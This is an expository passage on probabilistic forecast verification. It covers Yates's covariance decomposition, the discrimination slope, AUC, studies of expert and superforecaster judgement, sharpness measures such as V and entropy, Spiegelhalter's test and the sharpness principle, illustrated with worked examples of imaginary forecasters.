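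The first term is Murphy's uncertainty term, which is the variance of the outcomes. The third is the square of the bias, which is the gap between the average forecast and the base rate. The covariance is the mean of (p − p̄)(y − b), and it is positive if forecasts tend to be above their average when the event occurs. Yates called it "the heart of forecasting skill". As in Murphy's version, only the terms after the first depend on the forecasts, so the diagnostician with the worse Brier score could be the more skilled of the two.

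The covariance has a simpler form. Let m_1 be the mean forecast when the event occurs and m_0 the mean forecast when it does not. The mean of p × y is b × m_1, since y is zero for every non-event, and p̄ is b × m_1 + (1 − b) × m_0. Subtracting b × p̄ from the mean of p × y gives

covariance = b(1 − b)(m_1 − m_0).

Medical statisticians call m_1 − m_0 the discrimination slope. Moderate's slope is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, so the covariance of its forecasts with the outcomes is 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. Its forecasts have a variance of 0.09 and no bias, so its Brier score is again 0.25 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.16.

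Variance in the forecasts worsens the Brier score, but forecasts must vary to separate events from non-events. Yates therefore calculated the least variance that a given slope requires, which is (m_1 − m_0)² × b(1 − b). A forecaster achieves this minimum by giving one forecast for all events and another for all non-events. Yates called the rest "excess" variance. It is the scatter of forecasts among cases with the same outcome, and he suggested that it reflects the forecaster's response to things unrelated to the event.

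That reading underrates good forecasters. Moderate's excess variance is 0.09 − 0.0324 = 0.0576. Mixed's is slightly larger, at 0.0624, although Mixed is also perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score. A calibrated forecaster who is neither ignorant nor infallible must have some scatter, because some cases with a high forecast will be non-events. Merkle and Hartman also think excess variance is hard to compare across forecasters, because it depends on the covariance.

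### Thirty-eight people forecast basketball

To illustrate his decomposition, Yates asked 38 students and faculty members at two Michigan universities to forecast 20 college basketball games. For each game they picked a winner, gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 that the pick was right, and rated their knowledge of the teams as good, fair or poor. He included both famous and obscure teams so that knowledge would vary. He converted each answer into a probability that the home team would win. Home teams won 13 of the 20 games, so the base rate was 0.65 and the uncertainty term was 0.2275.

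The forecasts were poor. The mean Brier score was 0.2527, and only nine people beat the 0.2275 they would have scored by giving the home team a probability of 0.65 every time. Fifteen scored worse than they would have by always saying 0.5. On average, the forecasts put the home team's chances about 14 percentage points too low. The average slope was 0.074, compared with 1 for perfect forecasts, and seven people had negative slopes. The forecasts varied ten times as much as such a small slope required.

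The decomposition explains how three of the participants came by their scores.

| Participant | Variance of forecasts | Squared bias | 2 × covariance | Slope | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.127 | 0.280 | 0.176 |
| Just above the middle | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.243 |
| Worst | 0.093 | 0.014 | −0.034 | −0.075 | 0.369 |

The best forecaster had the largest bias of the three and considerable scatter, but made up for both by giving home teams higher probabilities in the games they won. The forecaster near the middle of the ranking hardly distinguished wins from losses, but did tolerably by keeping every forecast close to one number. The worst made bold forecasts and, if anything, gave home teams lower probabilities in the games they won. With only 20 games, chance could easily account for a slope of −0.075, and four of the 38 slopes differed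 significantly from zero.

Yates had also predicted that people would "collapse" their forecasts to 0.5 when they felt they knew little. They might reason that two outcomes they cannot tell apart must be equally likely, or they might fear looking silly after an extreme forecast. The data strongly supported this prediction, as the correlation between poor self-rated knowledge and distance from 0.5 averaged −0.65 within each person's answers. These amateurs made sharper forecasts when they felt they knew more, but self-rated knowledge had almost no relation to the forecasts' Brier scores (an average correlation of −0.007).

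Collapsing also makes a forecast of 0.5 ambiguous. It may come from someone with strong evidence on both sides or from someone with none.

### Too much attention to calibration

Yates complained that psychologists studied calibration almost exclusively. Lichtenstein and colleagues had devoted a review to it, and other researchers were training people to improve their calibration. Yates thought its appeal was largely "aesthetic", because a graph of forecasts against frequencies looks right when the points lie on the diagonal.

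He compared two market analysts. Stocks that Analyst A gives a 20% chance of rising do rise 20% of the time, and those he gives a 70% chance rise 70% of the time. Stocks that Analyst B gives a 20% chance always rise, and those he gives a 70% chance never do. An investor should hire B and do the opposite of what he forecasts.

The example works only if the investor has already seen B's record. If each analyst uses his two numbers equally often, A's Brier score is 0.185 and B's is 0.565, far worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 0.5. B has perfect resolution but a slope of −0.5, so the measure that Yates had considered central to forecasting skill ranks B below A.

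Yates's better evidence came from weather forecasting. In a 1973 summary of years of research, Sanders had found that miscalibration typically made up a much smaller share of the Brier score than poor sorting did. Forecasts were worse four days ahead than one day ahead mainly because forecasters sorted the days less well. Training experiments supported the same conclusion. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on each part of their scores, calibration generally improved but resolution stayed about the same. Yates noted that the trainers had apparently said little about how to interpret resolution, but he also doubted that feedback alone could raise it.

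### The area under the curve

In medicine, discrimination usually means that a model gives higher risks to the patients who go on to fall ill. *Discrimination and calibration of models predicting risk*, a University of Vermont web page, uses the example of a heart disease model, which should rank a 60-year-old with high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes above a healthy 20-year-old. The AUC measures how often the model gives the higher risk to the patient who falls ill, across all pairs of one patient who does and one who does not.

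The curve in the name is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the share of events that get a yes against the share of non-events that get one, for every possible cut-off, where a forecast at or above the cut-off counts as a yes. For Moderate, a cut-off of 0.8 gives a yes to 40 of the 50 events and 10 of the 50 non-events, so the point is 0.2 across and 0.8 up. Straight lines join this point to the bottom left corner, where nothing gets a yes, and the top right corner, where everything does. The area under these lines is 0.80.

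Counting pairs gives the same answer. Mixed has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of an event and a non-event, and a tie counts as half. Each of the 25 events with a forecast of 1 outranks all 50 non-events. Each of the 15 events at 0.6 outranks 40 non-events and ties with 10, which counts as 45. Each of the 10 events at 0.4 outranks 25 and ties with 15, which counts as 32.5. The total is 1,250 + 675 + 325 = 2,250, so the AUC is 2,250 / 2,500 = 0.90.

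| Forecaster | Slope | AUC | Resolution ÷ uncertainty term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Extreme | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Uninformed | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Under the widely used labels in Hosmer, Lemeshow and Sturdivant's textbook *Applied Logistic Regression*, an AUC from 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable, from 0.8 to 0.9 is excellent, and 0.9 or above is outstanding. Moderate and Extreme are therefore both excellent, although a patient for whom Extreme predicts certain relapse has a one in five chance of staying well.

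Forecasts can have a respectable AUC even when their probabilities are useless. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022) reports that investigators gave their trials an average 59.6% chance of achieving the primary outcome, but only 43.3% did. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.77 but a Brier score of 0.25, no better than forecasting 0.5 every time. The investigators were far more over-optimistic about deadlines. They gave their trials an average 72.2% chance of closing on time, but only 13.4% did, and the Brier score was 0.52. In the covariance decomposition, the squared bias is (0.722 − 0.134)² = 0.35, about two thirds of that score.

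Psychologists also apply the AUC to people's confidence in their own answers. *Metacognition about the past and future* (2016) added the Brier score because a person asked to predict success before each trial can sensibly give their average success rate every time, and the AUC would not reward this.

### What stretching does to the slope

Extreme's forecasts are Moderate's with their distance from 0.5 multiplied by 5/3. The order of the cases is the same, so the AUC stays at 0.80. The slope rises by the same factor, from 0.36 to 0.60, and exceeds Mixed's 0.52, although Mixed separates the cases better. If Moderate had forecast 0.55 and 0.45, the slope would have been only 0.06 and the AUC still 0.80. The slope therefore depends on both separation and sharpness, and a forecaster who can separate outcomes at all can raise it by exaggerating.

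The Brier score guards against this because the benefit of a stretch grows more slowly than its cost. Multiplying Moderate's distances from 0.5 by c multiplies the covariance by c and the variance by c², so that

Brier score = 0.25 + 0.09c² − 0.18c.

The Brier score is lowest at c = 1, where the forecasts are calibrated. At c = 5/3 it is 0.20, the same as Extreme's score. The slope alone reflects the greater separation when c rises above 1, but not the loss of calibration.

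For calibrated forecasters the ambiguity disappears. The variance of their forecasts is the same number as Murphy's resolution, so the equality that So and Sham rely on makes the slope equal to resolution divided by the uncertainty term. The table shows this for every forecaster except Extreme and Uninformed, who are not calibrated. (Uninformed's figures agree only because both are zero.)

Finley's tornado forecasts show how large the difference can be. Their slope is 0.523 (Peirce's score) when they are read as probabilities of 1 and 0, but 0.142 (Doolittle's score) when those values are replaced with the observed frequencies. The AUC is 0.76 in both cases, which would be rated "acceptable".

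### Experts, analysts and superforecasters

In research on expert judgement, "discrimination" usually means Murphy's resolution. The best-known study is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock scored about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics for calibration and discrimination. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, did better on both than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post that quotes the book, the best human forecasters' predictions explained barely 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the most elaborate statistical models explained 47% on average.

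Summaries of this work easily confuse separation with sharpness. In *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on the book, Collins correctly explains that a perfect discriminator gives 1 to things that happen and 0 to things that don't. But he then says that the discrimination score rises as predictions get closer to the ends of the scale. Resolution doesn't have this property, as Moderate and Extreme show.

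Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, state that discrimination is another name for resolution. They scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports between 2005 and 2011, each with a probability on a nine-point scale. The uncertainty term was 0.240, resolution 0.182 and the reliability term 0.016, for a Brier score of 0.074. Resolution was 76% of the uncertainty term, which they compare with 20% for Tetlock's best forecasters. The AUC was 0.94 overall, and higher for senior analysts (0.951) than for junior ones (0.909).

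These scores exclude forecasts worded too vaguely to have a number, and about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, whose outcomes were too ambiguous to code. Including either group with rough values raised the Brier score only to between 0.09 and 0.10.

The analysts were too timid. Events that they called likely happened even more often than they said, and unlikely ones less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected this by replacing each forecast f with

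f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a),

which pushes forecasts away from 0.5 when a is greater than 1. With a = 2.2, a forecast of 0.75 becomes 0.92. The reliability term fell from 0.016 to 0.0018. They had picked 2.2 because it worked best on these forecasts, so new ones would probably gain less. The formula preserves the order of the forecasts and merges no groups, so neither the AUC nor resolution can change. The slope must rise, though the analysts know no more than before.

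Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, objected to the comparison between 76% and 20%. Of the Canadian forecasts, 96% looked less than a year ahead, while the experts in the 2005 study had done worst on forecasts that often reached five years or more. Over half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The objection is sound, because dividing by the uncertainty term adjusts only for the base rate, and two sets of questions with the same base rate can still differ greatly in how predictable they are.

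A forecasting tournament avoids the problem by giving everyone the same pool of questions. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored one from 2011, and the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments inside it. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years, which had 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. They randomly assigned volunteers to get about 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone or in teams. After the first year they put the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12.

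Training and teamwork each improved resolution in both years, and the superforecasters did best. In the last week before a question closed, their mean Brier score was 0.07 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.26 for untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues attribute the superforecasters' accuracy largely to resolution, which they call "appropriate decisiveness", a phrase readers could easily take to mean sharpness.

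Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, list calibration, discrimination and AUC as three separate indices on which the superforecasters improved. They also report a proposal from a rival team, Steyvers and colleagues, to judge forecasters by AUC instead of the Brier score. Using the AUC assumes only that a higher number means a more likely event, and the ROC curve lets decision makers estimate how many false alarms to expect at each cut-off. This makes sense for someone who can choose the cut-off from a record of past forecasts. But someone who has to act on a single forecast of 0.9 needs the number itself to be right, which the AUC does not measure.

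The choice between resolution and covariance mattered in the same tournament. Merkle and Hartman computed both for four systems that forecast the same 76 questions every day. Their scores also use the original scale, on which the uncertainty term was 0.769. The variance of each system's forecasts can be calculated from the other terms of the covariance decomposition.

| System | Resolution | Covariance | Variance of forecasts | Reliability term | Brier score |
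| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.387 | 0.36 | 0.198 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.472 | 0.49 | 0.149 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.508 | 0.58 | 0.138 | 0.334 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.442 | 0.46 | 0.136 | 0.351 |

System 1 discriminated best by Murphy's measure and worst by covariance. Its forecasts varied least, so it seems to have separated the questions well but given probabilities that were too moderate. System 3 separated them less well but gave more extreme probabilities, and it had the highest covariance. Perfect recalibration would reduce each system's Brier score to the uncertainty term minus its resolution. That is 0.162 for System 1 and more for each of the others, so System 1 would go from the worst Brier score to the best. With only 76 questions, this calculation overstates how well all four systems would do, and the difference in resolution between Systems 1 and 2 is small.

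## Measuring how close forecasts come to certainty, 1953 to 2025

Stretching Moderate's forecasts to 0.99 and 0.01 would leave resolution and the AUC unchanged, but the public would see forecasts of near certainty. Sharpness measures this difference using only the forecasts.

### Separating the forecasts from the outcomes

The statistician Irwin Bross wrote about the sharpness of forecasts in 1953, but the word's meaning took decades to settle, and what Sanders called sharpness in 1963 still depended on the outcomes. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) made a clearer distinction by factoring the joint distribution of forecasts and observations in two ways. For a yes-or-no event, this distribution is a table of how often each forecast occurred with each outcome.

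One way of factoring the table multiplies how often the forecaster uses each probability by how often the event then follows. Sharpness depends only on the first factor, so Moderate and Uninformed are equally sharp. Murphy and Winkler called this factor "refinement", which is easily confused with DeGroot and Fienberg's refinement term, which depends on the outcomes. The other way combines the base rate with the distributions of forecasts among events and among non-events. The slope and the AUC are calculated from those two distributions.

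Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommended maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They considered quantities such as wind speed, for which a forecast is a probability distribution over the possible values. A forecast is sharper when this distribution is narrower.

They gave this advice because poor forecasters can pass the usual tests of calibration. In their simulation, a computer draws μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the observation from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Two others know μ but distort every forecast, in ways that roughly balance out.

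| Forecaster | Observations inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Distorted (first) | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Distorted (second) | 89.5% | 3.62 |

Over 10,000 rounds, all four forecasters' 90% intervals contained the observation about 90% of the time. The ideal forecaster's intervals were the narrowest.

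Which method is sharper can depend on which prediction interval is measured. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. A method that also used readings from nearby weather towers was the sharpest throughout. The other two were a standard time-series model and a simpler method that took the latest wind speed and added a spread based on its recent errors. The simpler method had narrower 50% intervals than the time-series model (2.63 against 2.74 metres per second) but wider 90% intervals (7.51 against 6.55).

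### The statistic V and its rivals

For a yes-or-no event the forecast is a single number, and the sharpness statistic V is the mean of p(1 − p). Multiplying out shows that

p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)².

V therefore equals 0.25 minus the mean squared distance of the forecasts from 0.5. A low V means sharp forecasts. V falls symmetrically as forecasts move from 0.5 towards 0 or 1, so forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 both contribute 0.09. It falls faster the further a forecast is from 0.5. Moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers its contribution by 0.01, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by 0.09.

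Several other measures also need only the forecasts. The table gives them for the five forecasters.

| Forecaster | V | Mean distance from 0.5 | Mean of max(p, 1 − p) | Mean entropy (bits) | Share at 0.1 or below | Share at 0.9 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Extreme | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
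| Uninformed | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 25% | 25% |

The mean of max(p, 1 − p) is the accuracy a forecaster expects given her own probabilities. It equals 0.5 plus the mean distance from 0.5, so the two measures rank forecasters identically. Moderate and Mixed tie on both, because Mixed's forecasts of 1 and 0 on half the cases are farther from 0.5 than Moderate's by the same amount that its forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 on the rest are closer. V squares the distances, which gives more weight to large ones, so Mixed is sharper by that measure. The tie is reasonable for someone who will only ever act on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls, while V is the natural choice for someone who scores forecasts by squared error.

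Entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, it measures in bits how much someone who believes the forecast expects to learn from the outcome. It usually gives the same ranking as V, but it falls more steeply near certainty. Suppose one forecaster always says 0.05 or 0.95, and another says 0.5 on a fifth of the cases and 0 or 1 on the rest. The first is slightly sharper by V (0.0475 against 0.05), but the second is clearly sharper by entropy (0.20 bits against 0.29).

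None of these averages distinguishes a forecaster who is nearly sure that events will happen from one who is nearly sure that they won't. A clinic that gives every patient a 95% risk of relapse has the same V as one that gives every patient 5%. Counting the forecasts near 0 and near 1 separately shows the difference, but the cut-offs are arbitrary. With cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9, moving a forecast from 0.89 to 0.91 changes the count, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.89 does not.

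### Why rare events make forecasts look sharp

V mixes the spread of the forecasts with their average level. Let m be the mean forecast. The mean of p² is m² plus the variance of the forecasts, and V is m minus the mean of p². So

V = m(1 − m) − variance of the forecasts.

For Mixed, m is 0.5 and the variance is 0.13, so V is 0.25 − 0.13 = 0.12. All five forecasters have a mean forecast of 0.5, so their V differs only because their variance does. In general, a forecaster can get a low V either by spreading the forecasts widely or by keeping them all close to 0 or all close to 1.

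If a disease affects 5% of patients and a doctor gives every patient a probability of 0.05, V is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, less than half of Mixed's 0.12. This low V makes the doctor seem almost certain about every patient, even though her forecasts have zero variance and zero resolution because they don't distinguish between patients.

*Forecast verification* defines sharpness so that a forecast of climatology has none. This conflicts with V, although both are partly right. A 5% risk is close to certainty for the individual patient, who would be surprised to fall ill, but the doctor needed only the base rate to state it. One remedy is So and Sham's ratio, the variance of the forecasts divided by m(1 − m), which is 0 for the doctor, 0.36 for Moderate and 0.52 for Mixed.

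Finley's tornado forecasts have the same problem. If the observed frequencies of 0.28 and 0.0085 are used as probabilities, their V is 0.0153, which makes them look extremely sharp. But always forecasting the base rate would give a V of 0.0179. Nearly all the apparent sharpness comes from the rarity of tornadoes, and the ratio is only 0.14.

A constant forecast can also have a low V even if the constant is wrong. Yates shows that always forecasting c gives a Brier score of b(1 − b) + (c − b)², where b is the base rate. If 30% of the doctor's patients had the disease, her Brier score would be 0.21 + 0.0625 = 0.2725, but her V would still be 0.0475. Yates points out that choosing a good constant takes knowledge. A banker knows roughly how often people default on personal loans, whereas a layperson would probably choose a number far from the actual rate.

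### The score a forecaster expects

V is also a prediction of the Brier score, because a forecaster who states the probability she believes expects a squared error of p(1 − p). To see how the actual score differs, note that y² = y when y can only be 0 or 1, so the squared error is p² − 2py + y. Subtracting p(1 − p) leaves (y − p)(1 − 2p). Therefore

Brier score = V + mean of (y − p)(1 − 2p).

If the forecasts are calibrated, y − p averages zero in every group of equal forecasts, so the added part is zero. For Moderate, Constant and Mixed, the actual score equals the expected score. Extreme has an expected score of 0 and an actual score of 0.20, while Uninformed has an expected score of 0.16 and an actual score of 0.34.

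In the Metaculus Journal, an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus calls V the "subjective expected score" and suggests comparing it with the actual score. An actual score worse than V suggests overconfidence or forecasts on the wrong side of 0.5, while a better one suggests forecasts on the right side of 0.5 but too close to it. The Canadian intelligence analysts must have scored better than their V, because the events they called likely happened even more often than they forecast.

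In simulations for the same post, exaggerating or softening ideal forecasts changed V much more than it changed the Brier score. For example, when the true probability is 0.8, forecasting 0.9 instead cuts V from 0.16 to 0.09 but raises the expected Brier score only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the expected score is nearly flat around its best value. Random noise had roughly the opposite effect, worsening the Brier score more than it changed V.

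The comparison accounts for the difficulty of the questions, at least as the forecaster sees it. *Predicating Predictivity* (2019), a blog post that discusses scoring, describes weather forecasters in Las Vegas, who can predict dry weather and be right about 90% of the time. The desert forecaster has the same advantage, and a Brier score of 0.09 looks less impressive given that V is also 0.09.

Paying forecasters for a small gap between the two scores would be a mistake because, as the Metaculus author notes, anyone can get a gap of zero by always forecasting 0.5. V and the Brier score are then both 0.25, whatever happens.

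### Spiegelhalter's test

Even a calibrated forecaster will rarely score exactly V on a limited number of cases, so it helps to know how large a gap luck can produce. The statistician David Spiegelhalter supplied a test for medical forecasts. Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, was concerned with giving doctors accurate and useful probabilities. If the forecasts are correct and the cases are independent, each (y − p)(1 − 2p) has an average of zero and a variance of (1 − 2p)²p(1 − p). The test divides the total gap by its standard deviation:

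Z = sum of (y − p)(1 − 2p) ÷ √[sum of (1 − 2p)²p(1 − p)].

When forecasts are calibrated and there are many cases, Z follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. In a simulation in the calzone software package's documentation (*Spiegelhalter’s Z-test*), the test wrongly rejected calibrated forecasts 4.9% of the time at the 5% level.

Uninformed has a total gap of 100 × 0.18 = 18. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.36 × 0.16) = 2.4, so Z is 7.5, far more than luck could explain. Moderate's Z is 0. Extreme has no Z because she forecasts only 0 and 1, which leaves no room for luck, so a single mistake proves her probabilities wrong. Constant has no Z either, because the factor 1 − 2p is zero at 0.5, so the test could not detect miscalibration in Constant's forecasts even if every event occurred.

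Because that factor is negative for forecasts above 0.5 and positive for those below, errors in the same direction can cancel. Suppose a forecaster says 0.8 and 0.2 equally often, but the event follows 90% and 30% of the time, so every forecast is 10 percentage points too low. The gap is 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.06 in the first group and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 in the second. On average, the Brier score therefore equals V, and the test has no tendency to detect the error. An average gap of zero is necessary for calibration but not sufficient.

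The manual for the *brier* command in Stata, a statistics program, gives a small example of this. A local pundit forecast a team's chances in 20 basketball games. His mean forecast was 0.4785, though the team won 65% of the games. The standard deviation of his forecasts was 0.2148, which implies a V of about 0.206 (after allowing for Stata's division by 19 rather than 20). His Brier score was 0.183, so he did better than he should have expected. Spiegelhalter's Z was −0.63, well within the range of luck, even though his forecasts averaged 17 percentage points too low, but 20 games are too few for any test to show much. Stata's p-value of 0.74 is one-sided, so it would be small only if he had scored worse than expected.

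### When a sharper forecast is a better one

V, the mean of f_k(1 − f_k), measures how certain the forecaster claims to be. The refinement term, the mean of o_k(1 − o_k), uses the observed frequencies in place of the stated probabilities, so it measures how certain she could justifiably be after perfect recalibration.

| Forecaster | V | Refinement term | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
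| Moderate | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Extreme | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Uninformed | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When every f_k equals its o_k, V, the refinement term and the Brier score are all equal. V and the refinement term can also be equal when the forecasts are miscalibrated. In any one group, the difference between f_k(1 − f_k) and o_k(1 − o_k) is (f_k − o_k)(1 − f_k − o_k), which is also zero when f_k and o_k add up to 1. If Moderate swapped its two forecasts, giving 0.2 where it now gives 0.8 and vice versa, V and the refinement term would both stay at 0.16, but the Brier score would rise to 0.52.

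The equality under calibration justifies the advice to maximise sharpness. Among calibrated forecasters who face the same cases, the one with the lowest V has the lowest Brier score. Ranking Constant, Moderate and Mixed by V therefore puts them in the same order as their Brier scores. Without calibration, the ranking means little. Extreme is the sharpest of the five forecasters but has only the third-best score.

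The general case was less clear in 2007, when Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration amounts to finding the ideal forecast. They deliberately stated this "sharpness principle" loosely because they did not know which kind of calibration it required. Several kinds exist for forecasts of a continuous quantity, and they showed that some are too weak. In one of their examples, observations alternate between a wide distribution and a narrow one. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, a forecaster can state distributions with variances of 0.52 and 0.13 whose intervals have the right coverage on average over the pair. These forecasts pass the calibration test but are sharper than the ideal forecast, with an average variance of 0.325 compared with 0.505 for the true distributions.

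Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, offered a proof that this could not happen with that kind of calibration. The example contradicts this result, and Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, records that the proof was wrong. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) had already linked the principle to the decomposition of proper scores, and the solution involved that decomposition. In 2011 Alexander Tsyplakov proved the principle for a stricter condition called autocalibration, which requires the outcomes that follow each particular forecast to have the distribution that the forecast states. For yes-or-no events, this means, for example, that 80% of the events forecast at 0.8 occur, and the proof amounts to showing that the Brier score equals V.

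Tsyplakov doubted that the principle had much practical use, because perfectly calibrated forecasts are so hard to produce. Pohle agrees and proposes replacing it with his calibration-resolution principle, under which forecasters make their forecasts as accurate as possible by jointly minimising miscalibration and maximising resolution. This follows from Murphy's formula, in which only those two terms depend on the forecaster. The new principle also applies to miscalibrated forecasts and to single-number forecasts, such as one of next year's inflation, for which sharpness has no meaning.

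Pohle returns to the simulation with the hidden number μ and judges each forecaster by the squared error of the forecast mean. The ideal forecaster, who knows μ, has an expected squared error of 1, and one who ignores μ and always forecasts 0 has an error of 2. A third forecaster knows μ but gets its sign wrong. This forecaster's distributions are as narrow as the ideal forecaster's, so the two are equally sharp. They also have the same resolution, 1, but the third forecaster's miscalibration is 4, which raises the error to 5.

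Another forecaster sees only a noisy reading of μ and uses it as his forecast. If the noise has a variance of 2, his error is 3, and he would do better to ignore the reading. If he recalibrates by forecasting a third of the reading, his error falls to 1.67. Forecasters often have to choose between more information and better calibration, for example when a larger model would use more information but might also introduce more systematic error. They can use Murphy's formula to compare the options, because an increase in miscalibration adds exactly as much to the error as an equal loss of resolution. The sharpness principle does not help with this choice because it assumes perfect calibration.

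Pohle still sees a practical role for sharpness because it can be calculated from the forecasts alone. Estimating resolution also requires knowing what tends to follow each forecast, which is very difficult when every forecast is a different distribution. Resolution is easier to estimate for yes-or-no events, since one can group forecasts by a single number, but only sharpness can be calculated before the outcomes are available.

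### More than two possible outcomes

When a forecast divides its probability among several outcomes, such as four candidates in an election, the measure closest to V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the outcomes, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is the score that a forecaster expects on Brier's original scale, and with two outcomes it is twice p(1 − p).

In *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, Syrjänen (2025) proposes a different measure and begins with four axioms. The measure should be 0 only when all outcomes are equally likely and 1 only when one outcome is certain. It should depend on the probabilities and not on which outcomes they belong to. It should change continuously as the probabilities change. It should rise whenever probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one without changing their order.

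His starting point is a forecast that simply rules outcomes out. With four candidates, ruling out one should count for 1/3, ruling out two for 2/3 and ruling out three for 1. To extend this to other forecasts, arrange the n probabilities from smallest to largest and call them p_1 to p_n. Then

S = sum of p_j(2j − n − 1)/(n − 1).

For four outcomes, the weights are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The forecast (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) has an S of 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, as it should. The forecast (0, 0, 1/4, 3/4) has an S of 1/12 + 3/4 = 5/6, which is higher because the forecast also favours one of the two remaining outcomes. A simpler measure that Syrjänen considers and rejects, the total distance of the probabilities from equality, gives both forecasts 2/3.

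The formula is a rescaled Gini index applied to the probabilities within a single forecast, so a forecast is sharp when it distributes its probability unequally. Syrjänen also derives S step by step. He starts with the least likely outcome and calculates how far its probability falls short of an equal share of what remains, as a fraction of the largest possible shortfall. He then moves to the next outcome. For (0, 0, 1/4, 3/4) the fractions are 1, 1 and 1/2, and their average, S, is 5/6. The steps show both how concentrated the forecast is and where the concentration lies.

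Syrjänen prefers S to the variance of the stated distribution because variance depends on where the outcomes lie on a scale. A forecast split evenly between no rain and very heavy rain has a large variance, even though it excludes everything in between. He also criticises entropy because it sometimes ranks forecasts in the opposite order to S. The forecast (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) rules out one candidate, while (0.1, 0.15, 0.15, 0.6) rules out none but has a clear favourite. The second is sharper by S (0.5 against 0.33), but the first is very slightly sharper by entropy (1.58 bits against 1.60).

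The axioms do not resolve this disagreement, because entropy satisfies all four once it is reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and so does the sum of squared probabilities. S differs from these measures because it changes in proportion to the amount of probability shifted and the number of ranks it crosses. This makes S easier to interpret but removes its connection to the Brier score. With two outcomes, S is the larger probability minus the smaller, which is twice the distance of either from 0.5. Its average over the cases is 0.6 for both Moderate and Mixed, so it does not distinguish them, whereas V does.

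S can also be high for forecasts with no resolution when some outcomes are rare. If one diagnosis applies to 90% of patients and two others to 5% each, a doctor who gives those three probabilities for every patient has an S of 0.85 and no resolution. Syrjänen warns that S does not measure whether forecasts are correct, and recommends that analysts use it alongside measures that do.

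## How far sharpness is independent of accuracy and calibration

The imaginary forecasters show that accuracy and calibration together do not determine how sharp a forecaster is, so calculating V can add information. But calibration narrows the range of V possible at a given accuracy, and one common measure of sharpness equals accuracy whenever the forecasts are calibrated.

### Changing one property at a time

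Moderate and Uninformed say 0.8 and 0.2 equally often, so both have a V of 0.16. Moderate is right in 80 cases out of 100 and perfectly calibrated, while Uninformed is right in 50 and has a reliability term of 0.09. We therefore can't infer a forecaster's accuracy or calibration from V alone.

Moderate and Extreme give probabilities on the same side of 0.5 in every case, so they have the same accuracy. But V is 0.16 for Moderate and 0 for Extreme, so accuracy alone does not determine V. Extreme is also worse calibrated than Moderate, so accuracy and calibration together might still determine V.

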